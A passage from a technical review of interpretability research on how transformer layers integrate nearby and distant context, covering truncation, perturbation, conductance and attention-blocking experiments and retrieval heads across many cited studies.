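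Further training changed attention in some layers, but the results don't show that these changes raised the scores. Training on long texts was not enough to raise them either. Training only on the search transcripts lowered the GraphWalks score by 25 points, while training only on the database transcripts raised it by almost 6. Comparing attention in these two versions of the model could help separate the changes that come with better performance from those that don't.

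### Local and global layers chosen by designers

When a model alternates sliding-window and global layers, its designers set part of its distance profile before training begins. The useful question is why the mixture works, beyond the computation it saves.

Local and global attention can detect different patterns. Li and Cotterell (2026) proved this in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* for transformers with limited numerical precision and no position encoding. With only global attention, a network can detect that an "a" occurred somewhere before a "b", but it cannot in general tell whether the two were adjacent. With only local attention, it can detect adjacent letters, but only near the end of the text, because the combined reach of its layers is limited. Finding the pair "ab" anywhere in a text of any length requires both.

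Li and Cotterell confirmed this in small networks trained on sequences of up to 40 letters. When half the heads could read only the previous letter and the other half could read all earlier letters, the networks recognised the pair without errors in sequences of up to 500 letters, but networks with only one type of attention made errors.

Li and Cotterell also trained 12-layer language models on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Mixing local and global heads within layers lowered perplexity by 11.5 to 69.7 points compared with global attention alone, depending on the position encoding. The best local window was a single token. A network can therefore gain from both ranges without having local layers at the bottom and global ones at the top. Li and Cotterell advise caution because the models and dataset were small.

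Networks that combine different types of layer may work better when each type is spread through the network rather than grouped. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares two arrangements of attention layers in a network whose other layers are recurrent. Both performed better than an ordinary transformer, but spacing the attention layers evenly appeared to work better than concentrating them in the middle, possibly because it gives every part of the network access to the whole context. If all the attention layers are in the middle, everything that depends on them must pass through that one section.

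The local layers can also affect how far the global ones attend. Some recent models use no position encoding in their global layers. According to *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026), the sliding-window layers add a bias toward recent text to the residual stream, and this bias then appears in the global layers' attention scores. The window in a local layer can therefore make a global layer attend more to nearby tokens.

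*Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) reports that in models combining recurrent and full-attention layers, the full-attention layers gave a larger share of their attention to the most recent tokens than those in ordinary transformers. Recurrent layers might be expected to have the opposite effect, by freeing the attention layers for distant text. Models with sliding windows, such as OLMo-3, showed no noticeable difference from ordinary transformers on various measures. The paper compares existing models that also differ in other ways, so the recurrent layers may not be the only cause.

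## Tests that shorten or alter the context

Attention weights show which tokens a layer reads from, but not how much its output depends on them. To measure that dependence, researchers change the distant text, leave the recent text unchanged, and compare the vectors the model produces at the same token before and after. This works for any architecture and needs no rule for excluding attention sinks.

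### Google DeepMind's truncation test

An early test of this kind appeared in *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts about how language models recall facts. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had found that early layers mostly combine the tokens of a name into a single representation at its last token. The text before the name had little effect. For example, adding "Mr" before "Michael Jordan" did not change the residual stream much.

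The team then hypothesised more broadly that roughly the first 10–20% of layers specialise in local processing, and that only later layers bring in text more than about ten tokens back. Tokenisers often split long words into fragments that are misleading on their own, so it would make sense for a model to piece words together before relating them to distant text.

The test has three steps:

1. Run a text from the Pile, a large collection of training texts, and record the residual stream at one token after every layer.
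2. Cut the text to its last few tokens, ending with the same token, and run the model again.
3. Compare the two vectors at each layer.

If the early layers depend only on nearby text, the two vectors should be almost identical there and differ more in later layers.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The residual streams of all tokens often share a large common component, which makes even unrelated tokens look alike. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), for instance, have a similarity of 0.98. If the mean over all tokens is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a similarity of −1. The team therefore subtracted the mean residual stream $\mu_\ell$ before comparing the full-text vector $h_\ell$ with the truncated one $h'_\ell$:

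$$s_\ell=\frac{(h_\ell-\mu_\ell)\cdot(h'_\ell-\mu_\ell)}{\lVert h_\ell-\mu_\ell\rVert\;\lVert h'_\ell-\mu_\ell\rVert}$$

As a rule of thumb, the team squares the similarity to estimate how much information the two runs share. If a state holds 100 independent pieces of information, a similarity of 0.9 suggests that the runs share about 81. This is exact if the truncated run lacks the other 19 and has nothing in their place. If unrelated content replaces the missing pieces, a similarity of 0.9 means that the runs share 90.

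### A soft specialisation

With five tokens of context, similarity was much higher in the early layers than in the later ones, but it was below 1 even in the early layers. Google DeepMind calls this a soft specialisation, because the early layers depend mainly on nearby text but also use some distant text. Similarity fell gradually between layers 0 and 10 and then roughly levelled off. Even with ten tokens, it was usually not close to 1.

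The team also cut the text to the current token alone, preceded only by a start marker. This tested whether similarity was high in the early layers simply because each layer adds little to the current token's vector, so that no cut could change it much at first. Similarity was much lower than with five tokens, even just after layer 0, so the lowest layer already takes in a good deal from neighbouring tokens.

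The current token explains some of the early similarity. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) examines 2,000 contexts in each of six models, 40 for each of 50 common final tokens. Sharing the final token made early states more alike, but the rest of the context also appeared to affect them from the first layer measured.

In GPT-2 small, layer 0 reaches well beyond ten tokens. The analysis *contextual attention heads in the first layer of gpt 2* describes six heads in this layer whose attention decays exponentially over about 50 tokens. Their combined output is roughly an unordered list of the tokens in that stretch.

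Similarity rose again in the final layer. The team guesses that the middle layers also hold distant information that will help predict later tokens, and that the model removes this information at the end to predict the next token. They had expected this kind of change to begin several layers earlier.

### Punctuation and common words

The similarities above are medians, and some tokens had far lower values. Many of these tokens were punctuation marks or common words such as "of", "the" and "it". Even after layer 0, with ten tokens kept, similarity was extremely high for less common words and word fragments, lower for common words, and much lower for punctuation.

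Google DeepMind offers several explanations. The model has to join a fragment to its neighbours before the fragment means anything, while a common word is clear at once, so the model can relate that word to distant text sooner. The model may also use a pronoun to collect information about the person it refers to, and a comma to summarise a clause longer than ten tokens.

For full stops and line breaks, part of the low similarity may instead be a side effect of cutting the text. Some of these tokens have very large vectors when they appear early in a text, and they act much like attention sinks. Cutting the text moves a later full stop close to the start, which may turn it into one of these sink-like tokens. Its vector would then change greatly even if the model had used nothing from far away.

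### The dispute over the curves

A reader of the post objected that the curves did not show different layers handling different ranges. The curves for five and ten tokens fall almost in parallel, which suggests that the same layers take in tokens up to five back and tokens five to ten back. The ten-token curve also falls mostly in the early layers. Since both runs include the last ten tokens, the reader thought this suggested that the early layers take in most of the information from further back. The one-token curve levels off sooner than the others, but the reader thought this might be because it had reached its lowest possible value.

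One of the researchers replied that five and ten tokens are both short distances, usually within one sentence. The hypothesis was that early layers attend less to text 100 tokens back, and roughly parallel curves are consistent with that. The reader answered that the test should then have included longer truncations.

The reader is right that these curves cannot establish the division. The ten-token curve does not distinguish a token 11 back from one 1,000 back, so its early fall could come entirely from tokens in the previous sentence. A 100-token curve would be more useful. It would support the hypothesis if it stayed near 1 through the early layers and fell later, and would count against the hypothesis if it fell together with the other curves.

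The reader also suggested measuring attention distances directly, while noting that irrelevant attention, such as that on sinks, might be hard to exclude.

### Differences inherited from earlier layers

Even with longer truncations, the test would not show what each layer does by itself. Let $\Delta_\ell$ be the difference between the two runs when they enter layer $\ell$, and let $u_\ell$ and $u'_\ell$ be what the layer adds in each run. Then

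$$\Delta_{\ell+1}=\Delta_\ell+(u_\ell-u'_\ell)$$

If a layer adds the same vector in both runs, any earlier difference between the runs remains. A difference that enters in layer 3 can therefore lower the similarity in layer 20, even though layer 20 reads nothing from the missing text.

The similarity curve can rise or fall without any change in how far the layers attend. Suppose that no layer after layer 3 reads from distant tokens, and that the state after layer 3 consists of 100 equal, independent pieces. If 20 of them differ between the runs, the similarity is 0.80. If the later layers add 100 pieces that are the same in both runs, it rises to 0.90. If 50 of those new pieces are instead computed from the 20 that differ, and so differ too, it falls to 0.65.

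Removing text can also affect a token indirectly, through neighbouring tokens that would have drawn information from that text in earlier layers. The test therefore measures the reach accumulated across layers, not the range of a single layer.

The results are easier to interpret in shallow layers than in deep ones. A similarity close to 1 after layer 3 is good evidence that the missing distant text had little effect in layers 0 to 3. A low similarity after layer 20 shows only that it had some effect in at least one layer up to that point.

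### Integration windows

Cutting a text removes all the distant tokens at once. In *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows to structure-yoked*, Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023) instead changed one word at a time to estimate how influence declines with distance. They call the resulting curve an integration window, a term from research on how the brain processes sound and language.

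They took 600-word passages from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts, and removed punctuation and capital letters. They replaced one word with another that a separate model considered likely in the same place. Then they ran GPT-2 small on both versions and recorded how much the activation of each unit (one entry of a layer's vector) changed at the swapped word and at every later position. For a distance of $\Delta$ words, the window is

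$$\theta(\Delta)=\frac{1}{IK}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|a_i[k+\Delta]-a_i^{k*}[k+\Delta]\right|$$

where $a_i[k+\Delta]$ is the unit's activation $\Delta$ words after position $k$ in text $i$, and $a_i^{k*}$ is the activation when word $k$ has been swapped. The average covers $I$ texts and $K$ swaps. Dividing by $\theta(0)$, the change at the swapped word itself, puts all units on the same scale.

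In every layer, the influence of a word fell sharply with distance, but it fell more slowly in later layers. The best fit was a mixture of a power law and an exponential:

$$\frac{\theta(\Delta)}{\theta(0)}\approx c\,(\Delta+1)^{-a}+(1-c)\,e^{-b\Delta}$$

An exponential loses the same fraction with every additional word and soon becomes negligible. A power law falls ever more slowly and so has a long tail. All three parameters changed with depth, with the layers numbered here from 1 to 12:

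| Parameter (median over units) | Shallower layer | Deeper layer |
|---|---|---|
| $c$, share of the power law | 0.108 (layer 1) | 0.274 (layer 11) |
| $a$, rate of the power law | 1.022 (layer 3) | 0.512 (layer 12) |
| $b$, rate of the exponential | 4.386 (layer 2) | 0.697 (layer 6) |

The exponential part falls to about 1% of its starting value after one word in layer 2, and to about 50% in layer 6. The power-law part retains 0.9% at a distance of 99 words in layer 3 and 9.5% in layer 12. The exponential part remains larger at distance zero even in the deepest layers, so the shift toward the power law is only partial. But because of its long tail, the power law accounts for 20 times as much of the total influence in the final layer.

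Skrill and Norman-Haignere found a similar lengthening in LLaMA and in roBERTa, a model that reads in both directions. In LLaMA, the lengthening came mainly from an increase in the power law's share, while the two rates changed little.

Because reach accumulates across layers, the windows would lengthen somewhat with depth even if every layer attended over the same distances. The short windows of the shallow layers are therefore more informative. They show that distant words had little effect on those layers, even if some heads attended to them. In deep layers, the windows show how much distant text influences the state, but not which layer brought it in.

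### Sentence boundaries

The windows also adapted to sentence structure. Skrill and Norman-Haignere joined five unrelated 12-word sentences without punctuation and compared swaps at the same distance, inside the current sentence and just across its boundary. In layer 1, crossing the boundary made almost no difference. In deeper layers, a word in the previous sentence had less influence than an equally distant word in the current one. The researchers' measure of this effect rose from a median of 0.003 in layer 1 to 0.074 in layer 12.

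The effect also appeared with sentences of 8 and 36 words and with noun phrases. It was somewhat smaller in natural paragraphs, where neighbouring sentences are related. Paragraph boundaries had no more effect than sentence boundaries, although the ChatGPT-written paragraphs did not always change topic. A deep layer's range in words therefore depends partly on where the sentence began, which a single average distance does not show.

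Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, reached a different conclusion about what marks the boundary. For GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, they compared each model's next-word predictions from 100 intact words with its predictions when only the last 1 to 20 were intact and the earlier words were removed, shuffled, or replaced with random ones. The difference between the predictions decreased roughly as a power law as the intact part grew, and dropped sharply once it included the whole current sentence.

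When Liu and Ding deleted the last punctuation mark, this drop almost disappeared, so the predictions seemed to depend more on the mark than on grammar or meaning. Skrill and Norman-Haignere found their effect without any punctuation, but they measured internal units, some of which may barely influence the prediction. Their sentences were also mostly unrelated, which makes a boundary easier to detect from content alone.

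The drop was larger when Liu and Ding shuffled or replaced the distant words than when they removed them. Wrong text can mislead a model as well as deprive it of information, so a large drop does not always mean that the original words were useful.

### Windows in an untrained model

In an untrained GPT-2, Skrill and Norman-Haignere found none of these patterns. Apart from a peak at distance zero, which they attribute to the residual stream, the windows were flat in every layer. A word 100 positions back had about as much influence as one 5 positions back, and sentence boundaries had no effect. Liu and Ding also found no boundary effect in a GPT-2 with random weights.

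Training therefore produced both the decline with distance and the difference between layers, at least in this model. It narrowed the windows most in the shallow layers, where influence became almost entirely local, and left longer tails in the deep layers. This is better evidence of a learned local-to-global pattern than a distance profile alone, because the test measures what affects the states and includes a random baseline. The flat average does not rule out the built-in bias towards the first token, since it combines swaps at many positions in the text.

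### Shuffling thousands of tokens

A 600-word passage is short for a current language model. In *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, Sun and Hsieh (2024) applied a similar test to texts of up to about 20,000 tokens. They shuffled the tokens in the long first part of each text and compared the vectors at the unchanged tokens that followed, with and without the shuffling. Shuffling keeps the same words, so a layer that responds only to the text's general vocabulary would look unaffected.

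Instead of subtracting the mean vector, Sun and Hsieh subtracted the average similarity $A$ between different tokens:

$$\text{ACCS}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(h_i,h'_i)-A$$

The name stands for anisotropy-calibrated cosine similarity, where anisotropy is the tendency of vectors to point in similar directions. If different tokens have an average similarity of 0.3, a similarity of 0.95 between the original and shuffled runs is high and gives a score of 0.65. If the average is 0.99, the same 0.95 gives a score of −0.04, because a token's vectors in the two runs are less alike than those of two random tokens typically are. Since $A$ can vary widely between layers, uncalibrated similarities could misrepresent the effect of depth.

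In a transformer with rotary encoding and about 500 million parameters, the score fell with depth, so deeper states depended more on the order of the earlier text. This held for books of about 1,000 tokens, the model's training length, and for artificial sequences of 16,000 tokens.

The result for the artificial sequences is harder to interpret because the vectors of different tokens had become very similar in the deep layers, and the score cannot exceed $1-A$. If $A$ is 0.95, for instance, the score is at most 0.05, even if shuffling changes nothing.

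Greater dependence on distant text is not always useful. On texts longer than those it was trained on, the small model depended on all parts of the text about equally, and its prediction error was very high. Sun and Hsieh interpret this equal dependence as a response to noise.

The Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which can process 128,000 tokens, behaved differently on books of 20,000 tokens. Shuffling the distant part changed the later vectors only slightly, and the score fell sharply once the shuffled part came close to the tokens being measured. Sun and Hsieh suspect that the models had seen these or similar books in training and could predict the text from memory.

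### Adding filler instead of removing text

Bogdan's filler experiment lengthened the text by adding filler after the opening phrase, and relations then became decodable only in deeper layers. The filler was essentially the same in every example, so anything a classifier could detect at the last word had to come from the opening phrase. Putting the filler before the phrase instead had almost no effect on accuracy. The shift to deeper layers therefore comes from the distance between the phrase and the token where Bogdan took the activations, rather than from the length of the text.

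Relations took several layers to emerge even in short phrases, so part of this delay may be unrelated to how far each layer can attend. If the model works out a relation at the second object, later tokens cannot pick it up until it has emerged there. But the shift also occurred for properties of single objects, which are available much earlier, so the slow emergence of relations cannot easily explain the whole delay.

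In the 80-layer Llama model, information from before the filler was clearest in the residual stream around layer 35, close to the second of the two peaks for short phrases. Bogdan speculates that the model may have two hierarchies, one that builds the meaning of a sentence and another that uses the first one's results to represent the wider context. Another explanation, also speculative, is that the model may return to the short phrase after attending to the rest of the text.

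Bogdan also trained classifiers on the output of attention alone, before the model adds it to the residual stream. This isolates what each layer adds, which partly avoids inherited differences. In the large model, the results zigzagged from about layer 40 to layer 70, with attention expressing the relation strongly in one layer and weakly in the next. The strong and weak layers were largely the same across experiments. A smooth progression from local to global processing would not produce this pattern.

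Some of what attention adds to a token must come from the token itself, so the attention output is an imperfect measure of how much a layer reads from distant tokens. Classifiers could recover an object's properties from this output even in two-word texts such as "An apple", where the other word provides no information about the object.

### Layer conductance

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, January 2026) seems to contradict the idea that deep layers depend more on distant text. The importance of recent tokens grows with depth in all four models tested, while the importance of the earliest tokens is small and declines.

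The study uses layer conductance, which estimates how much of a prediction passes through each position at a given layer. The calculation starts with an input of zeros in place of the token vectors and changes it gradually into the real text, as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The conductance of position $s$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$C_\ell(s)=\sum_d\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}\cdot\frac{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

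where $f$ is the model's score for the next token and $h_{\ell,s,d}$ is entry $d$ of the vector at that position. The first factor is the sensitivity of the score to the entry, and the second is how fast the entry changes. By the chain rule, the conductances of all positions in a layer add up to the total change in the score, so every layer divides the same total among the positions.

Rahimi and colleagues moved a ten-word window through each text one word at a time, so that the same words appeared in every position. They calculated the share of conductance in the last two words and in the first two. If all positions were equally important, each share would be 0.2. The last two words' share rose from about 0.3–0.4 in the early layers to almost 1 in the final layer. The first two words' share exceeded 0.25 in the early layers of Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo-2.7B, then declined.

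Windows of 50 words gave a similar pattern in GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Phi-2, with less weight on the middle of the text. Compared with nouns and verbs, function words such as "the" and "of" had a larger share of their importance in the most recent positions and a smaller share in the earliest.

Scrambling the words of a story hardly changed the profiles, which correlated above 0.99 with those of ordinary texts. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that the profiles reflect the model and not the text. But the profiles have only ten positions and one large peak at the end, so correlations will be high even if the profiles differ elsewhere.

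### Why recent positions can gain importance while attention reaches further

Conductance shows where information is at a given layer, not where it came from. Suppose the next word depends on a name eight words back, and a head in layer 15 copies the name to the last position. Before layer 15, the prediction depends on the vector at the name, so that position has high conductance. Afterwards, the prediction depends on the vector at the last position, and the name's own position may no longer matter. By attending eight words back, the head has increased the most recent position's share of conductance.

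In the final layer, the last position must have all the conductance, because the model calculates the next token from the vector at that position alone. This would be true even if all the information in the vector came from the beginning of a novel. Rahimi and colleagues also describe this result as expected.

A distant position stays important only while later layers still read from it, directly or through other tokens. A layer's conductance profile therefore reflects the information that later layers have yet to collect, whereas an integration window reflects what has been collected up to that layer. The same movement of information can shift conductance towards recent positions and lengthen the integration windows.

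The gradual rise with depth suggests that the models keep gathering information from earlier words through much of the network. But these windows contain at most 50 words, so the result does not show how late a model collects information from thousands of tokens back. Rahimi and colleagues note that testing longer texts would take much more compute, since the method needs a forward and a backward pass for every window and layer.

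## Tests that block long-range attention

Blocking tests stop some layers or heads from attending to distant tokens while leaving the text unchanged. Researchers can then compare how much blocking different layers harms the model's performance. Shortening or altering the text instead would change what every layer receives.

### What damage means

Researchers usually block long-range connections by setting their attention scores to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens. For instance, a window of 2,048 tokens in layer 10 removes every longer connection in that layer but none in the others. Researchers can also set a head's output to zero, but this removes its short connections as well as its long ones.

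If blocking a connection makes the predictions worse, the model normally uses that connection. But even if blocking a connection has no effect, the model may still use it. Suppose heads in layers 12 and 18 both copy a name from the first page of a text. Blocking both heads removes the name, but blocking only one changes nothing because the other still supplies it. Testing one head at a time would therefore make both seem unimportant.

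Blocking attention can also harm a model without removing any useful information. A trained model has never run with connections missing, so blocking them can produce vectors unlike any that occurred in training. In an extreme case, Llama-2-13B collapsed when Xiao and colleagues removed its attention sink.

Most later tests therefore keep the first few tokens visible. According to *SWAA* (2025), this stabilises a windowed model's output, but performance on long texts still drops severely, possibly because the model can't access distant information.

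Researchers can address this problem in two other ways. They can block an equal number of randomly chosen heads, which should harm the model about as much if the disturbance alone explains the effect. Or they can train the model with the restriction in place, so that it can adapt. However, a trained model may learn new ways around the restriction, so this method shows whether a network can manage without long-range attention rather than whether the original model used it.

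### Windowing the layers of Qwen3-4B

In *NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers of Qwen3-4B that most need full attention. An automated research system designed and ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper. The human authors confirmed that the results came from actual runs.

The model has 36 layers. The system gave all of them a 2,048-token window, with the first ten tokens always visible, and then restored full attention in one layer at a time. The score of layer $\ell$ is the resulting fall in the model's error on the correct answer:

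$$\Delta_\ell=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}}(\text{all layers windowed})-\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}}(\text{all except }\ell\text{ windowed})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}}$ is the average negative log-probability of the answer tokens. The scores are averages over 64 examples with prompts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Layer 15 had the highest score, followed by layers 9, 13 and 21. The system then kept full attention in the nine highest-scoring layers and tested the model on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about conversation histories of around 24,000 tokens.

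| Layers with full attention | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All 36 | 73.0% |
| Every second layer | 65.0% |
| The nine highest scores (1, 3, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 21, 34) | 64.6% |
| Every fourth layer | 54.2% |
| Nine chosen by their attention weights (2–6, 26, 29, 31, 33) | 38.2% |

The margin of error is about four percentage points, so the choice of layers clearly matters. The ranking was also fairly stable. With 16 examples instead of 64, seven of the nine layers stayed the same, and accuracy was 62.2%.

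The individual scores are small. Layer 15's score of 0.011 means that restoring its full attention made each correct token only about 1% more likely. One reason may be that long connections work together. If one layer carries a name from page 1 to page 5 and another carries it from page 5 to the end, restoring either one alone helps little.

The windows also apply only while the model processes the prompt. While it generates the answer, every layer can attend to the whole text. A layer could therefore be essential for copying the answer from 20,000 tokens back and still score zero. The ranking covers long connections between tokens of the prompt, such as those linking a question to an earlier conversation.

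Tang and colleagues argue that the scores reflect a need for distant text, because prompts of 1,500 tokens gave a quite different ranking (correlation 0.31). This is a weak control because a 1,500-token prompt fits inside the window, so windowed and full attention are the same computation and every score should be zero. The ranking for short prompts is therefore mostly numerical noise, which would correlate poorly with any other ranking. A more informative control would remove the same amount of attention from nearby tokens and compare the damage.

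### Whether the important layers reach furthest

The last row of the table comes closest to testing whether the layers with the longest distances are the important ones. It uses the criterion from *LightTransfer* (2024), which calls a layer lazy if most of its attention goes to the first few and the most recent tokens. The nine layers with full attention are the least lazy, so they give the largest share of their attention to the tokens in between.

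Only layer 3 is on both lists. Two random sets of nine layers out of 36 would share 2.25 layers on average, so the layers that attended most to distant text were no more likely than others to improve the answer. The attention-based list includes layers 2 to 6, perhaps because many models have broad attention near the input. Most of the layers with high scores lie between a quarter and 60% of the way up the model.

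This result comes from one test on one model, and the lazy share does not measure mean distance. However, it ignores attention on the first tokens, so attention sinks distort it less than they distort most distance profiles.

*LightTransfer* and Tang and colleagues both treat a layer as a unit, but the heads within it can differ greatly. *BOSCH* compares the two levels by giving a 1,024-token window either to whole layers or to selected heads. These are scores for Qwen3-8B at finding facts hidden in long texts, where the original model scores 99.1:

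| Share of the model with a window | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers, evenly interleaved | 72.9 | 19.0 | 12.7 |
| Heads, by the worst of six fixed rankings | 94.1 | 67.6 | 13.0 |
| Heads, by the best of six fixed rankings | 98.0 | 89.3 | 64.9 |
| Heads, by searching for the least damage | 98.9 | 90.3 | 72.7 |

Limiting half of the layers to a window nearly destroys the ability, while limiting half of the heads can leave most of it intact. Almost every layer probably contains some heads that need distant text and some that don't. The windows here stay in place while the model answers, which may be why interleaved layers did so much worse than in Tang and colleagues' test.

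The fixed rankings order the heads from local to global before any of them gets a window. They work well when a quarter of the heads are windowed but get worse as more are added, because a head's behaviour can change once others have lost their long connections. Some of the heads that the search windowed at 50% kept full attention when a larger share of heads was windowed. How much a head needs long-range attention therefore depends partly on which other heads still have it, so measurements of the intact model cannot determine this for each head separately.

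The search had an advantage on the test because it used the same kind of hidden-fact task. But it also did best on LongBench, a collection of more varied tasks. With half of its heads windowed, Qwen3-8B scored 41.8 on LongBench using the search and at most 34.7 using a fixed ranking. The unmodified model scored 57.1.

In *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) aim to replace most attention layers with linear attention, which requires less compute. They choose which layers to replace by scoring each layer's importance during a small amount of training, rather than measuring it in an unadapted model.

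### Long memory in only some layers

*Do Transformers Need Deep Long-Range Memory?* (Rae and Razavi, 2020) avoided the problem of unfamiliar states by training every network with its restriction from the start. It used Transformer-XL, which processes text in short segments and stores each layer's vectors from earlier segments so that later tokens can attend to them. This memory is normally the same length in every layer. Rae and Razavi kept a long memory of 2,304 positions in some layers and cut it to 128 in the rest, without changing the number of parameters.

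They trained 18-layer networks on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Layers with long memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| All 18 | 18.3 |
| Three, evenly spaced | 18.4 |
| The last three | 18.6 |
| The first three | 20.1 |

Three layers with long memory worked almost as well as 18, unless the three were at the bottom. In a 24-layer network that read single characters, long memory in the lowest 12 layers worked worse than long memory in the top layer alone. Four long memories in the middle also worked worse than four at the top or spread through the network.

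Rae and Razavi suggest that a network needs to build up representations from nearby text before it can search distant text effectively. A complete name is easier to look up thousands of positions back than a single character such as "A". This fits the short attention spans that Sukhbaatar and colleagues found in the lower layers of another network that read characters. The result on WikiText-103, which uses whole words, suggests that networks need nearby text for more than assembling characters into words.

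Shortening the memory of the other layers could even improve results. With four long-memory layers spread through the character-level network, the best memory length for the remaining 20 layers was about 512. This gave 0.974 bits per character, compared with 0.985 when every layer had a long memory. Access to distant text that a layer doesn't need can apparently make learning harder.

Rae and Razavi could not repeat the runs with different random seeds, though a difference of almost two points of perplexity is unlikely to be chance. The results show where long-range access is most useful when a network can adapt during training to where that access is placed, but an ordinary transformer, trained with full access in every layer, may still use the long connections in its lower layers.

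### Removing earlier tokens from the upper layers

Ben Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested ordinary trained models without retraining them. They used four 32-layer models of 6 to 7 billion parameters and intervened from a chosen layer $k$ upwards in one of these ways:

- Replace the vectors of all earlier tokens after layer $k$ with random vectors of the same length, or shuffle their entries.
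- Freeze the earlier tokens, so that higher layers keep reading their vectors from layer $k$.
- Skip attention altogether in all layers above $k$.

When the models had to name capital cities, freezing the earlier tokens in the top half of the network made almost no difference. Replacing those tokens with random vectors did little harm in the top 30% of layers. In many cases, accuracy was near chance if the change came below a certain layer and much higher if it came just above.

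In another experiment, Ben Artzy and Schwartz asked models for the capital of Italy and replaced the vector at "Italy" with one for "France" from another prompt. Making the swap in the lower two thirds of the network changed the answer to "Paris", but in the top third the answer remained "Rome" because the information about the country had already reached the last token.

They conclude that models first gather information from earlier tokens and then process it internally. There are clear exceptions. Skipping attention reduced a math-focused model to chance accuracy on simple sums, no matter which layer the skipping started from. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given paragraph, Llama-2-7B did just as well when attention stopped after layer 27. Mistral-7B did worse with every change, except that freezing did no harm in the last two layers.

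These interventions affect all earlier tokens, near and far. If a model performs just as well without any attention in its top layers, it does not need their long connections, at least for that task. If it gets worse, the connections it needed could have been only two tokens long. The prompts were also short, with a news article as the longest, so the results are little evidence of whether the top layers retrieve facts from tens of thousands of tokens back.

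Freezing removes even less, because the upper layers can still read every earlier token. They lose only what they would have added to those tokens. This may be why the models tolerated freezing from lower layers than they tolerated random vectors.

### What the second half of the layers contributes

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a similar division in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. In the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, they measured the ratio of the norm of each layer's output to the norm of the residual stream it is added to. This ratio fell sharply around the middle of the network, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. A head in layer 60 might therefore attend over a very long distance and still change the residual stream only slightly.

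A small addition can still be important if it points in the right direction, so Csordás and colleagues also skipped single layers and measured the effect. Layers in the second half mattered about as much as earlier ones for the current prediction. They then skipped a layer only at tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on these tokens, except for some layers at the very top.

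Later tokens thus rarely use what a layer in the second half adds to a token. If such a layer brings in information from far back, that information helps the prediction at that position and seldom travels further. Relays that pass information along the text would have to work mainly in the first half of the layers, as the relay in Jin and colleagues' unmodified Qwen3-8B does.

These results come from ten school mathematics problems, which contain little distant text. Skipping a layer also removes its feed-forward part, so the damage can't be attributed to attention alone.

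The boundary is not reliably at the halfway point, and its position depends on how it is measured. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) found the same general pattern in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The change usually came 55–75% of the way up when measured by whether layers mostly erase or strengthen what is already in the residual stream. It came at 86–97% when measured by where the model's likely next tokens begin to resemble its final prediction.

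### Retrieval heads

A layer can contribute little on average and still contain a head that the model cannot do without. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for such heads with needle-in-a-haystack tests. A head copies a token if it puts its largest attention weight on a token of the hidden sentence and the model outputs that same token. The retrieval score is the share of the sentence that the head copies:

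$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copies. A head that copies nine of ten tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called every head above 0.1 a retrieval head. In each of the models, from four families, this was 3% to 6% of all heads.

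Switching off the 50 heads with the highest scores lowered every model's result on the test to below 50%, while switching off 50 random heads lowered it much less. With only the strongest heads switched off, the models often reproduced part of the sentence, for example the sandwich but not the park to eat it in. With more heads switched off, they invented fluent answers. On questions about recent news articles, switching off the retrieval heads lowered Mistral-7B's score by up to 23%.

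Later studies confirmed the effect with stricter controls. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) switched off 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B, and recall of a random five-character code fell from 100% to zero. Switching off 87 other heads did not affect recall. In Qwen2.5-7B, recall was still 58% with 58 retrieval heads switched off.

*HeadMem* (2026) reports that a Llama model's score on texts of 32,000 tokens fell from 82.5 to 54.4 without 16 selected heads out of 1,024. Without 16 random heads from the same layers, the median score was 79.3, so depth doesn't explain the difference. The selected heads find words in the text that also occur in the question but miss evidence that shares no words with the question.

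All these tests remove whole heads. They are strong evidence that the heads matter for retrieval, probably because of their long connections, since the hidden sentence is usually far away. Blocking only the long connections would test this explanation more directly.

### Redundancy among retrieval heads

Bayram also weakened the heads without removing them. Rotary encoding turns some entries of the queries and keys quickly and others slowly, and the slow ones change little over long distances, so a head can use them to recognise content far back. Bayram set the slowest eighth of these entries to zero in a growing share of the retrieval heads and compared the damage with that from zeroing the fastest entries:

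| Share of retrieval heads changed | About 30% | 50–62% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra loss of recall, Qwen2.5-14B | 4.5 points | 58.5 points | 97.5 points |
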